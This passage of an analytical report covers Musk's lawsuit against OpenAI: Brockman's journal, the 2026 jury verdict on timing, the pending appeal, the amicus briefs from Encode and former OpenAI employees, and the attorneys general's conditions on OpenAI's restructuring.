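One of the cuts was misleading. The filing stated that Musk had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the notes of that September 2017 call, he asks how to turn the nonprofit into an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" that is also a "B-corp or C-corp", apparently using B-corp to mean a public benefit corporation. He also wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form". A company alongside a surviving nonprofit is roughly the arrangement he later sued over, though he did not specify which entity would control the other.

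Brockman's entries from November 2017 are worse for OpenAI. He wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", and that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

OpenAI says Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's terms, saw that accepting them in bad faith would be dishonest, and so never did. That explanation fits the line about a lie, but not another in which Brockman predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be" that they "weren't honest with him in the end" about wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI maintains that their preference "was not a secret", but Brockman's private note from the time is better evidence of what he believed than the company's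 commentary eight years later.

The journal supports Musk's claim that his co-founders misled him. But if they deliberately avoided committing to the nonprofit, it is harder to argue that they accepted his money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit.

### The trial

Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, six weeks later than Gonzalez Rogers had planned. Musk testified from 28 to 30 April. Over three weeks the jury heard from six technology billionaires and saw hundreds of pages of emails, texts and meeting notes, according to Tom's Hardware. The judge ruled that the risk of human extinction from AI was outside the trial's scope.

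Much of the testimony dealt with the same issues as the emails. Altman testified that he believed Musk had wanted complete control, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations came without conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, The Decoder (2026) reported.

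In closing arguments on 14 May, Musk's lawyer attacked Altman's credibility, while OpenAI's lawyer called the case an attack on a competitor and told jurors to ask "Who's telling the truth?" Law360's case page, *Musk v. Altman et al*, summarizes both arguments. OpenAI was by then worth $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Musk wanted $134 billion in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

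On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed for the same reason. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, The Decoder reported, and did not decide who was telling the truth about the mission.

The jury was advisory, so its verdict guided the judge but did not bind her. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict the same day and dismissed the claims.

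### When the clock started

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, which was three years for the main claims. devtake, a small technology site, lists three cut-off dates: 5 August 2021, 14 November 2021 and 5 August 2022. ForkLog's *Musk Loses Legal Battle Against Sam Altman and OpenAI*, which credits NBC News, also gives the two 2021 dates. The August dates are three and two years before Musk's federal complaint, so one claim probably had a two-year limit. The November date is three years before the amended complaint and most likely applied to Microsoft, which that complaint added as a defendant.

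The time limit for filing a claim like Musk's can start when the plaintiff learns, or should have learned, of the harm. OpenAI argued that any harm had happened before 2021, and its other co-founders said that Musk had known of the plans all along, according to PBS. The compilation contains plenty of evidence that he knew. In March and April 2018, Zilis told Musk that Altman was designing an investment with capped returns. On 6 March 2019, Altman sent him a draft announcement of the capped-profit company. Musk's only request was for OpenAI to be "explicit that I have no financial interest" in it. A three-year period starting from that exchange would have ended in March 2022, more than two years before the federal complaint.

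Musk's best document is a text he sent Altman on 23 October 2022, saying he was "disturbed" to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion and calling it "a bait and switch". All three of his claims would have been filed in time if he had first had reason to sue that autumn.

Musk also had a reasonable argument that knowing about the capped-profit company was different from knowing that OpenAI had betrayed the charity. Under the 2019 draft, the nonprofit's board would control the company, and any returns above the cap would belong to the nonprofit. A donor who believed that had little reason to sue. The jury nevertheless found that Musk knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). For the main claims to be too late, he must have known enough to sue before August of that year.

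The jurors could have reached this finding whether or not they thought OpenAI had kept its promises, since Musk could have noticed a betrayal and failed to sue in time. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, describes the verdict as "a statement about timing, not purpose" and says it shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to police nonprofits.

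### The judgment and the appeal

After losing on the question of timing, Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he wrote in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". She also suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, DW reported. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, though they do correct legal errors, such as using the wrong test for when the limitations period starts.

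The jury's unanimous verdict was advisory. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The Ninth Circuit would therefore review the judge's own findings, and the jurors' unanimity would matter less there than it did in news coverage.

As of December 2026, the status of the appeal is unconfirmed. On a web page about its disputes with Musk, OpenAI describes the outcome as "a verdict that the court has affirmed". Lawyers normally use "affirmed" for an appeals court's decision, but OpenAI names no appeals court and gives no date, so the company probably means that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict.

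## Briefs from Encode and former OpenAI employees

The founders' emails could show what OpenAI had promised Musk, but a charity also has duties to the public it serves, and neither side's lawyers represented the public. Encode in December 2024 and twelve former OpenAI employees in April 2025 asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to consider briefs on the public's interest. Both wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the business. The judge refused the employees' brief and reportedly accepted Encode's, but two state attorneys general did far more than the court to change OpenAI's restructuring plan.

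### Encode's argument

Encode is a youth-led group that counts more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. Its lawyers filed their proposed brief on 27 December 2024, the day after OpenAI published its plan to hand control to a public benefit corporation. Musk's side consented to the filing, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Hoffman and Templeton did not.

Encode compared the duties of those who run a charity with those of a public benefit corporation's directors. Under Delaware law, the people who run a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals", and this duty extended to OpenAI's capped-profit company because the nonprofit's board controlled it. The directors of a public benefit corporation must instead "balance" the public benefit against their shareholders' financial interests, and they owe no duty to the members of the public who stand to benefit. OpenAI's mission could therefore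 lose its legal priority even if the mission statement stayed the same.

This is a sound reading of the law, though Encode pushed it too far in places. Its lawyers asked how a company that had to seek returns for investors could "legally" help a competitor. But a duty to balance leaves directors a lot of discretion, so they could decide that safety came first. Encode could more defensibly have argued that nothing would require directors to put safety first, and that shareholders could replace them if they did.

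The question about helping a competitor referred to the OpenAI Charter, a set of principles OpenAI published in 2018. In it, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The aim was to avoid a race in which developers skipped safety precautions to stay ahead. But OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified and how close they had to be, so the promise depended on the people in charge. That makes Encode's concern about who controls OpenAI more serious.

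The second safeguard Encode cited was the board's power to cancel investors' equity. Altman had written in October 2022 that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety", in one of the messages OpenAI had published two weeks earlier to discredit Musk. Canceling the equity would remove any financial reason for investors to press for a dangerous release. Encode pointed out that the nonprofit could not do this once it was only a shareholder.

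Encode's last argument was that control over AGI is a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell "for any price". OpenAI had told investors that money might not matter much after AGI, and Altman had said that AGI would "get built exactly once". Encode asked what a buyer could offer in return if that were so. The argument works best against OpenAI because it assumes the company's own predictions are true. A court that doubted them could decide that a financial adviser can put a value on control.

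### Hinton and Russell

Two days after the filing, Encode (2024) issued a press release with statements of support from two computer scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, said OpenAI had received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it abandon its promises when they became inconvenient "sends a very bad message to other actors in the ecosystem". Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said the board would lose the ability to prevent OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk, and so was "giving up its own reason for existing".

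The two men did not sign the brief, and their statements mention neither Musk nor his other claims. Gizmodo's headline, *Godfather of AI Throws Support Behind Elon Musk’s Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, therefore overstates Hinton's position. He opposed the restructuring, which Musk was also suing to block.

### The twelve former employees

On 11 April 2025, five weeks after Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked her to accept a brief from twelve people who had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists them as Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. Most had worked on AI safety or policy.

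Unlike Encode, the former employees could describe what OpenAI had told its staff. Executives had repeatedly stressed that nonprofit control was important to the mission, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure*. The employees also said OpenAI had used the structure to recruit people who worried about safety. Some had turned down Google or Anthropic, a rival AI company, because they trusted the nonprofit's oversight, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. The former employees cited Altman's May 2023 testimony to the US Senate that the nonprofit's main beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors".

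If that account is right, OpenAI's structure brought in donations and also helped it hire people who might otherwise have worked for competitors. This was a new point, and it suggests that employees saw the nonprofit's control as more than a formality. It helped Musk's own claim less, because what OpenAI told recruits from 2018 on is weak evidence of what it had promised a donor earlier.

The employees largely agreed with Encode about the plan itself. CNBC quoted them as writing that giving up the nonprofit's controlling role would "fundamentally violate its mission". They also thought OpenAI could "no longer credibly commit" to helping a safer rival, because shareholders would have reason to race ahead instead.

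OpenAI replied, "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere", which did not answer the former employees' objection about control. The company added that it would have the same structure as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". That was a fair answer to anyone who thinks no AI developer should be a public benefit corporation, but Anthropic started out as one and had no controlling charity to remove. OpenAI's more substantial argument, which Reuters also reported, was that it had to end the nonprofit's controlling role to raise money from investors, and that the nonprofit's stake would grow with the company. A $40 billion funding round depended on finishing the change by the end of 2025.

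### Markov's declaration

Todor Markov, one of the twelve, added a three-page declaration about Altman. OpenAI had made departing employees sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticizing the company. Those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. The Decoder reported that Altman at first denied knowing about this, but that documents with his signature later surfaced. Markov concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees.

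Markov reasoned that if Altman had lied about the agreements, he was probably lying about other important things, including his commitment to the Charter. Markov called the Charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff but placed "no real check" on OpenAI's growth. His accusation about the agreements rests partly on documents, while the one about the Charter is an inference about Altman's character.

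Markov had interests on both sides. He worked at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but he told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won.

Markov's declaration is also in tension with the brief it accompanied. The twelve former employees wanted to preserve the nonprofit's control because it protected the mission, but Markov thought the Charter had not restrained OpenAI in practice. Both can be true if the board had real legal powers and rarely used them, but then keeping the structure would not be enough to protect the mission.

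### Why the judge treated them differently

Gonzalez Rogers refused the former employees' brief, which made factual assertions, while ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the twelve employees' recollections could not help with that decision, however reliable they were.

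Encode had filed while the injunction request was pending, when both the public interest and the evidence were relevant. Its brief also made factual claims, citing opinion polls and Altman's messages. So timing probably explains the different outcomes at least as well as content does. The employees would have had a better case for being heard if they had filed in December, though the judge might still have wanted their accounts as sworn testimony.

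It is also unclear how much Encode gained. The March order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California does not confirm the acceptance, because Gonzalez Rogers did not mention Encode or list its request among the motions she was resolving. When she discussed the public interest, she did not address the Charter, the power to cancel equity or the claim that control was priceless.

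### Support for nonprofit control, not for Musk

Neither group backed Musk's whole case. Encode supported only the request to stop the restructuring and took no position on xAI's boycott claim, Microsoft's board seats or Altman's investments. Its view that no price was high enough conflicts with Musk's offer six weeks later to buy OpenAI's assets. Markov wrote on X that the employees' filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk and everything to do with the public interest".

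Many of the same people also made the argument outside Musk's lawsuit. Fortune reported that more than 30 experts, including Hinton, Russell and nine former OpenAI employees, signed an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene.

OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of its critics. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy went to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and served him with a subpoena for documents in the Musk case. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, which had three full-time employees. Calvin said OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). He said it had demanded all his private communications about SB 53, a California AI transparency bill that Encode supported and that became law that September. The demands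 also covered any role Musk had in founding Encode and any contact with him or Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, according to a report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. Calvin replied that no such documents existed.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said subpoenas were a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit. He argued that Encode's support for Musk, and funding that it had not "fully disclosed", raised legitimate questions about whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. According to The Decoder, Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only commented on how to harmonize the bill with other standards. Calvin thought those proposals could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements.

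Kwon's question about Musk was reasonable in a lawsuit against Musk. Encode had partly answered it in December 2024, when it told the court that nobody except Encode and its lawyers had paid for the brief, but that statement did not cover the rest of its funding. The demand about SB 53 is much harder to justify, because a group's conversations about a state bill have little to do with whether OpenAI broke a promise to a donor. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that also received a subpoena, said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but that the company wanted what amounted to a list of everyone the group had talked to about the restructuring.

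None of this proves that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, but its head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, was also critical, writing in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great". Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded.

### OpenAI changes the plan

By then OpenAI had dropped the part of the plan that both briefs opposed. On 5 May 2025, less than four weeks after the employees filed, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The capped-profit company would still become a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder.

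OpenAI attributed the decision to talks with the two attorneys general and to unnamed "civic leaders". It did not credit Musk, Encode or the former employees. The attorneys general are the most likely cause. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) dates the start of the state's review to 9 October 2024, before Musk asked for the injunction and well before either brief. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, also had a power that outsiders lacked, because state law makes her the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Public pressure may have strengthened her position, but there is no direct evidence that either brief changed OpenAI's mind.

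In October 2025, Jennings and Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, conditionally agreed not to object to the final version. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out Bonta's conditions in 28 numbered paragraphs, and Jennings's are similar.

### Did the conditions meet the briefs' concerns?

The nonprofit kept formal control, which was the employees' central demand. Through a special class of shares, its board alone appoints the new corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. But the board may give up those shares. It must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, which would allow time to go to court but does not let the office block the change itself. Encode had wanted control not to be for sale at all.

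How much the nonprofit's control matters depends on who exercises it. The same people can sit on both boards, though the nonprofit had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors were not on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try to remove Altman in 2023, but failed. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) likewise described the nonprofit as "nominally" in control.

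The attorneys general got more on Encode's main legal objection. When the corporation's directors decide safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The duty to balance the two presumably still applies to commercial questions such as prices and who gets access, although OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity and not only to avoid harming it. The California memorandum also leaves "safety and security issues" undefined, so the directors have some room to decide which rule applies.

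Neither state's published conditions include the power to cancel equity. Altman had told employees in May that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", and the limits on investors' returns ended with the old structure. Instead of the power to cancel equity, the nonprofit has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk rules would allow. The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the corporation but may attend all its board meetings.

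The committee's power to hold back one model for a month, say, is probably more useful in most emergencies, because canceling everyone's shares would be so destructive that a board might never dare to do it. But the committee already had this authority before the restructuring, so the conditions preserved that safeguard without replacing the power to cancel shares. Halting a release also leaves investors with their stakes and the same reason to push for the next release.

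The Charter's promise to help a safer rival formally survived. The California terms require the corporation to publish the Charter, and Jennings's office says the corporation will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. But neither set of published conditions mentions the promise or specifies what would trigger it, so it remains as vague as it was in 2018. A nonprofit that can replace the directors is better placed to keep the promise than one that only owns shares, which partly answers the employees' point about credibility.

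The attorneys general treated control as something that could be priced. Jennings hired an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to help analyze the deal, and Bonta's agreement depended partly on the terms being financially fair to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also gained free access to the corporation's research, models and staff where it reasonably needs them, but it does not have exclusive use of the technology. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI exists, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025).

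Encode had also complained that nobody can hold a public benefit corporation's directors accountable on the public's behalf. The conditions improve on this by giving state officials that role. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, the corporation must publish a yearly report on its mission, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes over the memorandum. Much still depends on OpenAI's candor, since Bonta relied on information from the company when he agreed.

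Musk's lawyer, Toberoff, rejected the settlement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), saying, "The AGs cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal". "Hastily" seems inaccurate, since the review in Delaware had lasted more than a year. But Toberoff was right that the deal did not settle Musk's claims. The California memorandum expressly left other litigation unaffected, and the case went to trial.
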